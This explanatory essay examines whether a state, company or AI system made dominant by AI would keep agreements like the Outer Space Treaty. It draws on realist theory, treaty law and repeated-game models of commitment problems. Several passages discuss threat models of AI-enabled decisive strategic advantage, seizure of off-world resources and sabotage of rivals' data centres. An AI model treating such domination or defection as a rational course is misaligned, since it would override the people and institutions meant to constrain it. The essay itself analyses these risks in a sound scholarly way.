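# Would a power made dominant by AI keep earlier agreements on space? The realist argument examined

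## What does the argument claim?

The realist argument about space agreements is that if artificial intelligence gave one state, company or other group overwhelming power, that actor would keep only the existing promises it wanted to keep. This would apply even to promises not to take the resources of space for itself. Realism is the school of international relations that explains what states do by power and self-interest, in a world with no authority above them. The school is much older than AI, and its classic writers had alliances and borders in mind. The AI version uses their reasoning and adds a forecast about technology.

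### The Outer Space Treaty

The main agreement at stake is the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967 and came into force that October. It had 116 parties on 1 January 2025, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). The treaty has seventeen articles, most of them a paragraph or two long, and the United Nations (2002) reprinted the full text in its collection of space treaties.

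Under Article I, states must explore and use outer space for the benefit and in the interests of all countries, whatever their level of development, and every state is free to do so on a basis of equality. The article does not specify how large the benefit must be, or how a state that mined an asteroid should pass it on. Under the non-appropriation principle in Article II, no nation may appropriate outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Lawyers disagree about whether this covers material that somebody has dug out and carried away.

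Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private firms and other "non-governmental entities", which it must authorise and continuously supervise. If an American company fenced off a lunar crater, other countries would complain to the US government. This arrangement works as long as governments can control their companies, which they might not be able to do if AI made a company the dominant actor.

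None of the Outer Space Treaty's seventeen articles creates a court, an inspectorate or a power to punish. A party that expects harmful interference from another's project may ask for consultations, and parties may visit each other's stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. The treaty has no provision for what happens if the other side refuses. Isnardi (2020), in *Problems with Enforcing International Space Law on Private Actors*, looked for enforcement mechanisms across all five UN space treaties and found very little. The Liability Convention of 1972 provides for a claims commission, but its decisions are binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound, and it had never heard a case. The one dispute to enter the procedure, over a Soviet satellite that scattered radioactive debris across Canada in 1978, ended in a diplomatic settlement.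 Enforcement of the Outer Space Treaty itself falls to national courts and regulators, which may be tolerable when the offender is a small satellite firm but provides no remedy when the offender is the state that runs the courts.

### What there is to take

Off-world resources are matter, energy, orbits and sites beyond Earth, from lunar ice to sunlight and other stars. Energy shows their scale most clearly. *Space governance*, a profile by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth at less than a billionth. Earth's size and distance from the Sun confirm this. Seen from 150 million kilometres away, Earth is a disc about 6,400 kilometres in radius, so it catches roughly 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light.

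Humanity uses energy equivalent to only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Given how little of the Sun's light reaches Earth, this means the Sun's total output is around twenty trillion times present human consumption. Even a partial Dyson swarm (a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun) that caught a millionth of the light would collect some twenty million times the energy the world uses now, before conversion losses.

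Nobody can build such a thing today, which is one reason the treaty has been fairly easy to keep. According to 80,000 Hours, getting a kilogram into orbit cost roughly $50,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. Even at the lower price, little besides satellites earns back the cost of the launch.

### The forecast about AI

The forecast is that relative power may change abruptly during the AI transition, the period in which AI comes to do most research and production. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in the 2025 Forethought paper that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort, on the trends they describe, would still be growing at least 25-fold a year when it matched the human total. They expect this to bring a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, with robots and factories whose output could double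 every few years or even every few months. At that pace, a country one year behind its rival would lag by as much progress as previously took ten years.

The extreme form of such a lead is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other assets large enough to allow complete world domination. The dominant actor is whoever holds this advantage, whether a state, coalition, company, faction or AI system. It might never use the advantage, so predicting any particular act from its ability to dominate requires a further argument.

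### The premises

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Parties keep an agreement they would rather break because breaking it is costly.
2. The costs come from the other parties' power: their ability to retaliate, to withhold trade or to fight.
3. AI could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, and a lasting one.
4. That actor would act as one, with a single set of aims and a single will.
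5. It would gain by taking what the agreement denies it.

Therefore, only the dominant actor's own values would restrain it.

An actor defects when it breaks an agreement for its own gain while the other side keeps it. Let G be what the actor gains by defecting, C the loss that others can impose on it in return, and V the weight it gives to keeping its word or to the interests of the people it would be cheating. The actor keeps the agreement as long as G is smaller than C + V. In ordinary international relations, C provides much of the reason to keep agreements, and realists would say nearly all of it. If C depends on other parties' power, and one actor's lead reduces that power to almost nothing, then C also falls to almost nothing, and the agreement survives only if G is smaller than V.

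The conclusion fails without the premise that the actor would act as one. A government contains courts, ministries, generals and perhaps voters, and some of them might punish a leader who tore up a treaty. That punishment would not come from the treaty's foreign parties, so it need not shrink when they grow weak. The conclusion also depends on the lead being "lasting". An actor that expects rivals to catch up in ten years still has to consider what they will do to it then, so a short lead lowers C but does not reduce it to zero.

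Realists claim only that the agreement would add nothing to the dominant actor's own inclinations. They do not predict that the actor will seize the asteroids, since V might be large, or the actor might have no particular wish for more than its share, in which case G is small.

### Whether the treaty would still be law

People who argue about this often confuse a claim about law with a claim about motive. The legal claim is that the treaty stops being binding once the balance of power behind it is gone. The claim about motive is that nobody can make the strong party obey.

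The legal claim is doubtful. A state can withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty by giving written notice under Article XVI, but withdrawal takes effect a year later, and until then the state remains bound, however powerful it has become. General treaty law also allows a state to plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) limits this plea to cases where the change was unforeseen, the original circumstances were essential to the parties' consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state that has only become much more powerful than its partners would have trouble meeting that test.

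Realists can concede that the non-appropriation principle would remain in force. Their argument needs only the claim about motive, so proving that the principle is still law does not answer it. A court judgment is likewise valid even if no bailiff can reach the debtor, but the creditor still doesn't get paid.

Legal force can still change what happens, at least for a while. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in the Forethought paper that if an exclusive grab for space resources clearly violated international law, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could. That seems right, and it is consistent with the realist argument, because a clear rule helps the other parties see a breach and act together against it only while they have the power to do so.

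### Who makes the claim, and how firmly

The same Forethought paper states the argument more bluntly than anything else in the AI literature. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China making a deal before either knows which will reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Each side might well prefer a guaranteed 20% of all later power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. But once superintelligence exists, they write, the winner will no longer have an incentive to share. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

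Moorhouse gives a numerical example of this bargain in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Suppose each power holds 10 units of resources today, would hold 10,000 if it won a decisive strategic advantage, and would fall to 1 if it lost. Suppose also that each cares about orders of magnitude, so that going from 10 to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. An even chance of winning is then worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each of them 5,000. The split remains better for both until one side's chance of winning passes about 92%, which is quite late in the race. But once one side has pulled ahead, it could break the agreement and take the full 10,000 instead of keeping its 5,000.

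States usually keep their agreements because they fear sanctions and damage to their reputation, but Moorhouse says these threats "don't matter" if a great power can win a decisive strategic advantage by reneging. Yet he is "more hopeful than not", though "fairly unsure", that a resource-sharing deal could work. His hope rests on new ways to secure such a deal. The two powers might grow at the same pace and watch each other closely enough that no single betrayal could be decisive. They might hand some authority to AI systems built to enforce the terms even against their own makers, or jointly build an AI-controlled force strong enough to police them both.

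Both proposals are consistent with the realist reasoning. Growing in step would prevent anyone from gaining a decisive lead, and a joint enforcer would keep C high after the other party has become weak. Moorhouse accepts that promises without power behind them are fragile and looks for a new source of power. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has no such source, so his optimism about future deals gives no reason for optimism about the treaty.

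The 80,000 Hours profile lists a more cautious version among the objections to working on space governance at all. Transformative AI could change society and government so widely that early work on space rules would be especially likely to get "washed out". This claim is weaker than the realist one and in some ways easier to believe, since it doesn't require a malicious actor or a power that dominates the world. Rules can lose their force because the institutions that upheld them have changed too much.

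MacAskill still recommends early rules. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he writes that superintelligence "plausibly confers a decisive strategic advantage", and he also proposes limiting the taking of off-world resources by banning ownership of certain kinds or quantities, requiring multilateral approval, or making agreements that take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. He would also like new space laws to require international agreement for any claim to resources beyond the Solar System. He says these ideas need further research and expects many to turn out misguided.

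The two views are consistent, provided the rules have time to work before anyone's lead becomes decisive. MacAskill worries that a country or company with a temporary advantage could make it permanent by taking unowned resources in the Solar System, and so outgrow everyone else without using force. In that case the seizure would come before the dominance, so rivals would still have some power to defend the rule when someone broke it. They would have no such power if a single actor had already become dominant on Earth before large-scale industry in space began.

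## Where does the realist view of treaties come from?

The idea that a promise is only as good as the power behind it is about 2,400 years old. The writers realists cite for it argued different things, so this section distinguishes three claims. The no-constraint thesis is that treaties never make a state do anything it would not have done anyway. The balance thesis is that treaties constrain states, but only while the parties can hurt one another. The coincidence thesis is that when states appear to comply, it is mostly because they had no wish to do otherwise or gave in to a stronger power.

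### Promises between unequals

Realists usually begin with Melos, a small Aegean island that Athens attacked in 416 BC with 38 ships and about 3,000 soldiers. Thucydides recounts the negotiations in *The Melian-Athenian Dialogue*, part of his history of the war between Athens and Sparta. He describes the Melians as Spartan colonists who had refused to join the Athenian empire. The Athenian envoys told them to leave justice out of the discussion, because questions of right arise only when neither side can overpower the other. Otherwise, they said, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

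The Melians then argued from Athenian self-interest. Athens might fall one day, they said, and would then want the fair treatment it was refusing to others. They also warned that attacking a neutral would turn every other neutral into an enemy, and that Sparta was bound to help Melos, its own colony. The Athenians thought these dangers remote or manageable, and at Melos they were right. No Spartan army came, and the town surrendered that winter. The Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children, twelve years before Athens itself lost the war.

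However, Athens had no treaty with Melos to break, and the famous words are those of the Athenian envoys, with whom Thucydides may not have agreed. A less famous speech in book 3 of his history applies the balance thesis to a treaty. Envoys from Mytilene, an Athenian ally that had just revolted, tell the Spartans that an alliance is reliable only if each side fears the other equally, because a side that would like to cheat then has no advantage to exploit.

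Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), starts from the premise that people are roughly equal. One man may be stronger or cleverer than another, but not by enough to claim a benefit that others could not claim as well, because the weak can kill the strong by stealth or by joining together. In Part II, he writes that covenants without the sword "are but Words". In his view, people follow the laws of nature, such as justice and mercy, when they have the will to and can do it safely, but they have no assurance that others will do the same. Hobbes's remedy is a sovereign strong enough to punish those who don't, but states have no such sovereign above them.

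Hobbes's argument depends on its premise that people are equal. Equality makes other people dangerous to everyone, and so gives everyone a reason to want enforceable promises. It also gives them a reason to keep those promises, as Hobbes argues in his reply to a sceptic he calls the Foole. Later in *Leviathan*, while explaining God's right to rule, he considers what would have happened if some man had possessed "Power Irresistible". Such a man, he says, would have had no reason not to rule everybody at his own discretion. Hobbes did not think any human being had ever been in that position.

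Spinoza, in *A Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), applies similar reasoning to treaties in more detail than Hobbes did. He argues that a person's natural right extends exactly as far as his power, and that a promise is valid only while it is useful. If a robber makes me promise him my goods, I may trick him, and if I vow to eat nothing for twenty days and then see that this would injure me badly, I may eat. Likewise, a covenant between allied states holds only as long as the danger or advantage behind it lasts. Spinoza observes that states which sign treaties still take every precaution against the stronger party breaking them, and he asks who in his senses would trust the promises of someone with "the will and the power to do what he likes". He even thinks a ruler ought to break a promise that injures his own country, because he made an earlier and more solemn one to his subjects.

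Spinoza returned to the subject in chapter 3 of the *Political Treatise*, which he left unfinished when he died in 1677. He writes that a treaty lasts as long as the motive for it, which is either fear of harm or hope of gain. Once one state has lost both motives, the treaty no longer binds it, and the other state should blame its own folly for relying on a partner that put its own welfare first. Both states knew from the start that whichever first stopped being afraid would do as it pleased. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the same commitment problem between the United States and China.

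Two points in that chapter support a less pessimistic view. First, hope of gain is a separate motive from fear, so a state that has nothing to fear from its partners may still keep a treaty because it wants something from them. Second, Spinoza thought that the more states join a peace, the less any one of them can threaten the rest and the more firmly each is bound. By that reasoning, a treaty with 116 parties, like the Outer Space Treaty, should be unusually sturdy unless one party becomes stronger than the other 115 combined.

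Spinoza also holds that a state does no wrong when it breaks its word, because he equates right with power. Few lawyers today would accept this, and the realist claim about motive does not depend on it.

### Law and the balance of power

Thinkers who believed firmly in international law have also held the balance thesis. In the first volume of his standard treatise *International Law*, published in 1905, the jurist Lassa Oppenheim drew five morals from the history of the law of nations. The first and most important was that such law can exist only if there is a balance of power among states. No central authority can enforce the rules, so states have to keep one another in check, and one that became too strong for the rest "will naturally try to act according to discretion and disobey the law".

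Oppenheim's fifth moral is much more optimistic. He thought international law grows as public morality rises and economic ties between countries multiply, and he considered "immeasurable progress" guaranteed because he saw both forces as permanent. He was writing nine years before the First World War. But his optimism is consistent with his view that law depends on a balance of power, since the balance makes law possible and morality and trade then determine how much of it there is.

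His evidence for the first moral was the ages of Louis XIV and Napoleon. These are reasonable examples of powerful states overriding the rules, but coalitions eventually defeated both rulers. They show how a state behaves while it is trying to dominate a continent and others are still fighting it. Neither ruler got far enough to show whether a state that had already won, and had nobody left to fight, would go on breaking rules or would settle down and enforce them.

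Hans Morgenthau, who trained as a lawyer in Germany and became the leading American realist of the mid-twentieth century, adopted a weaker version of Oppenheim's claim. E-International Relations' *E.H. Carr, Hans J. Morgenthau, and International Law* explains that Morgenthau thought international law is decentralised because international society is, and that it rests on what states want and how power is divided among them. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), he wrote that there is no international law where states have neither shared interests nor a balance of power.

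The word "neither" implies that either support might be enough. Morgenthau thought that shared interests explained most everyday compliance. States respect each other's diplomats and honour extradition treaties because they all gain from doing so, and they seldom need to threaten anyone. He saw the balance of power as a general deterrent that mattered in the rarer cases where a state had a serious reason to break the rules. He also said that states had observed most international law for most of its history. A realist of Morgenthau's kind would therefore expect a dominant actor to keep the many agreements that still suited it, and would worry about the few on which its interests had diverged from everyone else's.

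### Do treaties change what states do?

*The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994) comes closest to the no-constraint thesis. Western governments hoped at the time that NATO, the European Community and similar bodies would keep the peace after the Cold War. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, defined institutions as rules that states negotiate about how to cooperate and compete. He wrote that in the realist view institutions have "no independent effect on state behavior". Two sentences later he wrote that they matter "only on the margins", and he concluded that their influence is minimal. Because he allows them some effect, he does not quite hold the no-constraint thesis, although his most quoted phrase expresses it.

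He derives his pessimism from five assumptions. No authority stands above states; every state has some capacity to attack; none can be certain of another's intentions; each wants above all to survive; and each thinks strategically about how to do so. He argues that these conditions make states fear one another and try to gain power relative to their rivals. Before signing an agreement, a state has to consider whether the other side will gain more from it and whether the other side will cheat. Cheating is especially dangerous in military matters because weapons can shift the balance of power fast enough for the cheat to inflict a decisive defeat.

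Yet the states in Mearsheimer's theory can make agreements, even with their enemies, that roughly reflect the distribution of power and satisfy each side's worries about cheating. His example is the arms control treaties of the Cold War. If those treaties worked because neither superpower could gain much by breaking them, they support the balance thesis. They are still poor evidence that treaties do nothing, because the two rivals would hardly have spent years negotiating agreements they had no use for.

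Governments put a great deal of money and effort into institutions, which is also the obvious objection to Mearsheimer's argument about institutions in general. He attributes this to Americans finding realism distasteful and so preferring to believe in institutions, but governments with no such distaste join them too. His main illustration is NATO, which he considered an American tool for managing the Soviet threat. He said that with the Soviet Union gone, the alliance would have to disappear or reconstitute itself around the new distribution of power. It had sixteen members when he wrote and thirty-two by 2024. If that counts as reconstitution, it is hard to think of any outcome, except NATO carrying on exactly as before, that would have proved him wrong.

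*The Limits of International Law* (2005), by the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, gives the fullest defence of the coincidence thesis. They begin with a border that two countries have respected for decades, which could have four explanations. Neither country may want the land on the other side (coincidence of interest). One may want it but fear the other, which is stronger (coercion). Each might gain from a raid but hold back because the other would raid in return (cooperation). Or both may simply need to know where the line is so that their patrols don't collide (coordination). The border would look equally peaceful in all four cases, and a lawyer might credit the law each time. Goldsmith and Posner argue that much of what passes for compliance with international law is coincidence of interest or coercion.

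Goldsmith and Posner's best-known case is the old custom that navies at war do not seize coastal fishing boats. The US Supreme Court declared it binding law in 1900, after American ships had captured two such boats off Cuba. Goldsmith and Posner found that navies mostly left fishing boats alone when the boats were not worth the trouble, and took them when there was a military reason to.

This kind of argument is a useful corrective for anyone who credits the law with every treaty that states have kept. It is harder to establish as a general thesis, because that requires knowing what each state would have done in each case without the rule. Goldsmith and Posner do not claim that it covers everything. They accept that treaties can support real cooperation, particularly between two states that deal with each other repeatedly and can each retaliate, which is again the balance thesis.

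### The claim the AI argument needs

The no-constraint thesis would damage the argument about AI, which assumes that something restrains states today and would stop restraining them once one actor had an overwhelming lead. If treaties never constrained anyone, the Outer Space Treaty would have no effect now for such a lead to remove.

The coincidence thesis fits the Outer Space Treaty rather well, since nobody could yet profit from breaking the treaty and so it hasn't been tested much. But the AI argument doesn't depend on that thesis. Even if the treaty has made governments give up things they wanted since 1967, a realist could argue that the constraint came from the other parties' ability to respond and would disappear with that ability.

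So the balance thesis is enough. It is also the easiest of the three claims to defend, because it is compatible with most of what people say in favour of treaties. It predicts that treaties will often work between states that can hurt one another, so high rates of compliance and arms control agreements that lasted for decades do not refute it.

The thesis does not include a forecast that the balance of power will disappear. Mearsheimer expects at least three great powers, China, Russia and the United States, to remain for the next fifty years, according to the foreign affairs magazine India's World. A realist who agrees with him about treaties and about this forecast has no reason to expect a dominant actor.

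### Consent and the price of force

If the balance thesis is right, a state vastly stronger than its treaty partner should break the promises it dislikes. In 1977 the United States promised to hand over the Panama Canal, despite strong opposition at home. It showed that it could hold the canal by force in December 1989, when it invaded Panama and overthrew the country's ruler within weeks. It still handed over the canal on 31 December 1999, eight years after the Soviet Union collapsed, when no other power could have forced it to.

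A realist can answer that Panama was not powerless. Saboteurs could have closed the canal easily, a garrison would have had to guard it indefinitely, and Jimmy Carter's government had argued that a treaty Panamanians accepted would keep the ships moving more reliably than troops would. This is a fair answer, but it stretches the meaning of "power" from the ability of states to fight each other to the ability of a population to disrupt a canal. If every kept promise counts as proof that the weaker side had some power after all, the thesis can never be wrong. It needs a more definite meaning, such that a treaty constrains a party to the extent that others can make breaking it do that party more harm than good. The arrangement in Panama also still depends on American forbearance. In his inaugural address of January 2025, Donald Trump said that the United States would take the canal back.

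Carter's reasoning about the canal is an example of the best reply to the realists, which is that dominant powers keep rules because ruling by consent is easier than ruling by force. A state that rules by force has to watch people, garrison them and put down their revolts, whereas people who find the arrangement tolerable mostly run it themselves. To get their cooperation, the strong state has to accept limits on what it does, and it gains from this as long as the limits are less of a burden than the garrisons would be. The political scientist John Ikenberry gave the argument its best-known form in *After Victory* (2001), a study of how the winners of major wars have built international orders. He added that a winner expects to decline eventually, and that rules others have accepted may go on protecting its interests after it can no longer impose them.

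The United States after 1945 is the main example. It had just won a world war and for four years was the only country with nuclear weapons. Ruggie (1995), replying to Mearsheimer, points out that American policymakers had institutional aims as well as an interest in the balance of power. They pursued these aims through the United Nations, the creation of NATO and European unification, and he says realists consistently opposed them. The episode shows that a very strong state may want rules, but it is weaker evidence that such a state will obey rules it has come to dislike. Washington could use its veto in the UN Security Council to block any enforcement action against itself. It also had a rival in Moscow, which gave it a reason to make concessions to keep willing allies.

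Spinoza had already made the same reply about rulers and their own subjects. In the *Theological-Political Treatise* he writes that rulers seldom give thoroughly irrational commands, because they keep their power by looking after the public good, and he quotes Seneca as saying that nobody holds on to a tyrant's power for long. He reasons that subjects never give up so much of their power that their rulers can stop fearing them. He adds that if people could lose their natural rights so completely that they had no further influence on affairs, a ruler could maintain "the most violent tyranny" with impunity, but he takes it for granted that this could not happen.

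Realists reply that AI might make force a better option than consent for a dominant power, or bring that much closer, because consent saves less as the cost of coercion falls. Suppose that controlling other countries by force costs the power 100 units a year. Governing by consent costs it 70, made up of 20 in administration and 50 in forgoing things it has promised not to do. Consent therefore saves it 30. If the cost of force falls to 80, consent saves only 10, and if it falls below 70, the power does better to break its promises and use force.

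Force has been hard to use mainly because it takes people. About half of the soldiers who landed on Melos came from Athens's allies and from other islands, and eight of the 38 ships came from Chios and Lesbos. Four years later, after Athens had lost an army and a fleet in Sicily, both islands revolted. A power that relies on other people to enforce its will has to keep them reasonably content. If machines could do the surveillance, the fighting and most of the productive work, the dominant actor would need far fewer people to cooperate, and its subjects would lose the influence that Spinoza thought they would always have.

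Better technology has not made force cheap so far. The United States had an enormous technical advantage in Afghanistan, spent about $2.3 trillion there according to Brown University's Costs of War project, and left in 2021 with the Taliban back in power. But much of the expense and difficulty came from keeping soldiers in the country, the American public's limited willingness to keep them there, and dependence on an Afghan government and army that collapsed. These are the burdens that autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would be most likely to reduce.

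AI could also make consent easier to win. A very rich power might hardly notice the concessions it had to make. The 50 units in the example would then shrink along with the resources needed to use force, and keeping its promises could remain the better option. But an actor with very persuasive AI might win people's consent without conceding anything, or while breaking its word. Spinoza thought that the ruler with the most influence over his subjects' minds has the firmest rule.

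The consent-based reply to realism is weakest for off-world resources. Consent saves the strong party money when it needs other people to do something, such as work, trade, pay taxes or let ships through a canal. An actor mining asteroids with its own robots would need other people only to stay out of the way. Other countries could penalize the seizure only by withdrawing their cooperation on Earth, and only if the dominant actor still needed it.

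## When does breaking an agreement start to pay?

A threat of retaliation protects an agreement only if a party that breaks it would lose more from the retaliation than it would gain by cheating. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two parties each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

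Suppose two powers have agreed not to mine the ice at the Moon's south pole. Every year that both keep the agreement, each gets a payoff R (reward). If only one mines, it gets T (temptation) and the other gets S (the sucker's payoff), the lowest of the four payoffs. If both mine as open rivals, each gets P (punishment).

Both would mine if they faced this choice only once, but if they face it every year, each can threaten to retaliate if the other breaks the agreement. The simplest and harshest policy is to keep the agreement until the other side breaks it, and then never cooperate again.

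### How much the future has to count

Whether that threat works depends on the shadow of the future, which is how much expected later dealings count in a choice made now. The discount factor, δ, measures this as a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a payoff next year is worth 90% of the same payoff today, and a payoff the year after is worth 81%.

Keeping the agreement for ever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−δ). Breaking it brings T once and P in every later year, which adds up to T + δP/(1−δ). Keeping it is at least as good as breaking it when

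δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In this game, the gain from defecting (G) is T − R, and the loss that others can impose in return (C) is δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). R is 3 throughout the table, while the stronger party's other payoffs vary.

| Position of the stronger party | T | P | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | G | C, if δ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 18 |
| Well ahead | 9 | 2.5 | about 0.92 | 6 | 4.5 |
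| Overwhelming lead | 9 | 8 | none | 6 | −45 |

An evenly matched party gains 2 in the year it cheats and loses 2 in every later year, so it keeps the agreement even if it values each year only half as much as the one before (δ = 0.5). A party that is well ahead gains 6 by cheating, and its rivals can take back only 0.5 a year afterwards. That loss deters it only if it is very patient, and it still cheats if it values each year 90% as much as the one before (δ = 0.9).

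With an overwhelming lead, the formula gives a threshold of 6, which no discount factor can reach. Open conflict is now worth 8 a year to the leading party and cooperation only 3, so it would prefer the conflict that is meant to punish it for breaking the agreement. At a δ of 0.9, it would keep the agreement only if acting on its values were worth more than 51 to it, while the agreement's whole future is worth 30. These figures assume that the lead lasts. A party that might lose its lead would have more to fear from breaking the agreement.

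Some degree of patience is enough to sustain an agreement, however large the prize for breaking it, as long as P stays below R. If T were 1,000 and P were still 1, a party with a δ above 0.998 would keep the agreement. So the enormous amount of energy in space does not by itself doom an agreement to share it. The agreement fails for good once the stronger party would do better in an open scramble than under the agreed terms.

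Better monitoring helps up to that point. The "year" in the formula stands for the time a cheat can benefit from a breach before the others notice and respond. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, builds this delay into a model of treaty-making and finds that a shorter delay makes agreements easier to enforce. If rivals could respond to illegal mining within a month, the party that is well ahead would need a δ of 0.92 a month, which it would have even if it valued a payoff a year away at only 38% of a payoff today. Fast detection does not restrain a party with an overwhelming lead, because that party does not mind being caught.

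Such a party might still keep a different agreement. If new terms gave it 8.5 a year, with T at 9 and P at 8, the threshold would fall back to 0.5. Fearon argues more generally that the less a state loses from having no agreement, the more likely it is that only agreements favouring that state are enforceable. On this reasoning, a dominant actor might well demand a new treaty instead of abandoning the old one and signing nothing, though the weaker side might have nothing left to offer.

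### Do people behave this way?

In laboratory experiments, people respond roughly to the incentive that the formula describes. *Facing the Grim Truth* reports an experiment in which people played against robot opponents, and cooperation was worthwhile if the chance of another round was above 0.5. When that chance was 0.1, 9.5% of people cooperated in the first round, and when it was 0.7, 76% did. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, in which people played one another, found that where threats could not sustain cooperation, it fell to low levels as the players gained experience. Their *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016) pooled data from many such experiments and found that cooperation was more likely where threats could sustain it. The players in these experiments were not governments, however, and did not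 have planets at stake.

But passing the threshold does not guarantee cooperation. Blonski and Spagnolo point out in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* that the formula leaves out S, what a party gets when it cooperates and the other cheats. Suppose a party thinks the other is equally likely to keep its word or to cheat from the start. Cooperating is then worth the risk only if δ is at least 1 − (R − P)/(T − S). For the evenly matched party, with S at 0, this raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. If S is −100, because a party that is cheated once never recovers, the threshold rises to 0.98.

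*Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, 2011) reports an experiment in which a stricter threshold of this kind predicted behaviour well. This is bad news for agreements made during the AI transition. A single successful breach might then decide everything, so two powers could be patient enough to cooperate and still not risk it.

### When power is about to shift

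Each party's position is fixed in the table, but a party might move from the top row to the bottom one within a few years, and its partner might foresee this.

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same problem in models of coups, civil wars, party politics and wars between states. In one of them, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a poor majority governs a country and a rich elite can mount a coup only during a slump. The majority would like to prevent a coup by keeping taxes low for several years. But once the economy recovers, the elite can no longer threaten a coup, and the majority will raise taxes again. The elite foresees this and seizes power during the slump, although a coup destroys wealth that the two sides could have shared.

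Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, applies the idea to two states that divide a pie of size 1 in every period. State 1 is growing stronger. The states cannot settle peacefully if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

B is the present value of all current and future pies, or 1/(1−δ). M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what states 1 and 2 can each secure by fighting now, and M₁(t+1) is what state 1 could secure by fighting one period later. The left side measures how fast power is moving towards state 1. The right side is the bargaining surplus, what remains after each state has received as much as it could take by force. Peace fails when power shifts by more than the surplus in a single period.

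Suppose, for example, that δ is 0.9, so B is 10, and that the winner of a war takes everything but the war destroys 20% of it. Today each state has an even chance of winning, so each can secure 4 by fighting, and the surplus is 2. Next period, AI will raise state 1's chance of winning to 95%, which will let it secure 7.6. The left side is then 0.9 × 7.6 − 4, or 2.84, which is more than the surplus of 2.

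State 2 therefore attacks, because fighting is worth 4 to it and the best peaceful offer it can believe is worth only 3.16. Under that offer, it gets the whole pie this period, worth 1. From then on, state 1 will insist on the 7.6 it could take by force, leaving state 2 with 2.4, which is worth 2.16 today. Both states would prefer a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, to war, but state 1 cannot commit to it.

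The condition holds because the shift is fast. If state 1's chance of winning rose to the same 95% in three steps of 15 percentage points, the left side would never exceed 0.68, and the condition would not hold. Powell (2004) also shows that the condition can never hold in a repeated game whose circumstances stay the same.

The condition also depends on how much a war would destroy. For very patient states, it requires the shift in the chance of winning to be larger than d/(1−d), where d is the share of what the states are fighting over that a war would destroy. If d is 20%, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If d is 50% or more, no shift is large enough, which would seem to rule out a deliberate nuclear war. Sabotage destroys much less. If it destroyed only 2% and could settle the contest as decisively as a war, a shift of little more than two points would make it worthwhile.

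Powell noted in 2004 that his earlier work had found differences in economic growth too small to cause wars in this way, though he added that it is very hard to choose realistic numbers for such simple models. The kind of AI transition that MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast could shift power much faster than ordinary growth does. Anyone who expects a slower transition has less reason to expect bargains to collapse.

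States do not always go to war, even when they expect a large shift in power. Powell (2006) cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower seems to have considered attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear force. Eisenhower feared the cost of deterring the Soviets indefinitely, but the United States did not attack. Powell's condition identifies a motive for war, but leaders may also have other kinds of motives.

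Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) consider the theory incomplete because it does not explain how fighting solves the problem that caused it. An attack on a leader's data centres, for instance, would delay the leader, but the leader could rebuild them, and its rival would then face the same choice again.

Off-world resources raise a further difficulty because they could themselves be a source of power. Energy collected in space might run the factories and computers that determine which side is stronger. Powell discusses an earlier model by Fearon in which states bargain over territory that confers military strength, as the Golan Heights did in 1967. In that model, states can hand over such territory piece by piece without war if each piece changes the balance only slightly, but war comes when one concession makes the other side suddenly much stronger. Two powers might therefore find it easier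 to divide a Dyson swarm as it grew, a few collectors at a time, than to agree on who should have a site that would immediately give its owner a decisive advantage.

### Haggling over a very long future

In the repeated game, agreements are easier to enforce when states give more weight to future payoffs, but Fearon shows that they are also harder to reach. The longer an agreement will last, the more each state stands to gain by holding out for better terms.

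Fearon's model has two possible deals, and each state prefers a different one. Both states lose the benefits of cooperation while each waits for the other to give in. In one example, leaders discount future payoffs by 10% a year and the winner of the haggling does 20% better than the loser. Even in the slowest outcome the model allows, they reach agreement within a year about 63% of the time and wait one year on average. The average wait would be ten years, by Fearon's formula, if leaders discounted the future by only 1% a year.

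A treaty dividing the resources of the Solar System would last about as long as any treaty could. If the AI transition takes less than a decade, a ten-year negotiation could end after one party had already won. But Fearon's prediction of delay depends on having only two deals to choose from, and he accepts that compromise offers and obvious solutions, such as an even split, can speed up negotiations.

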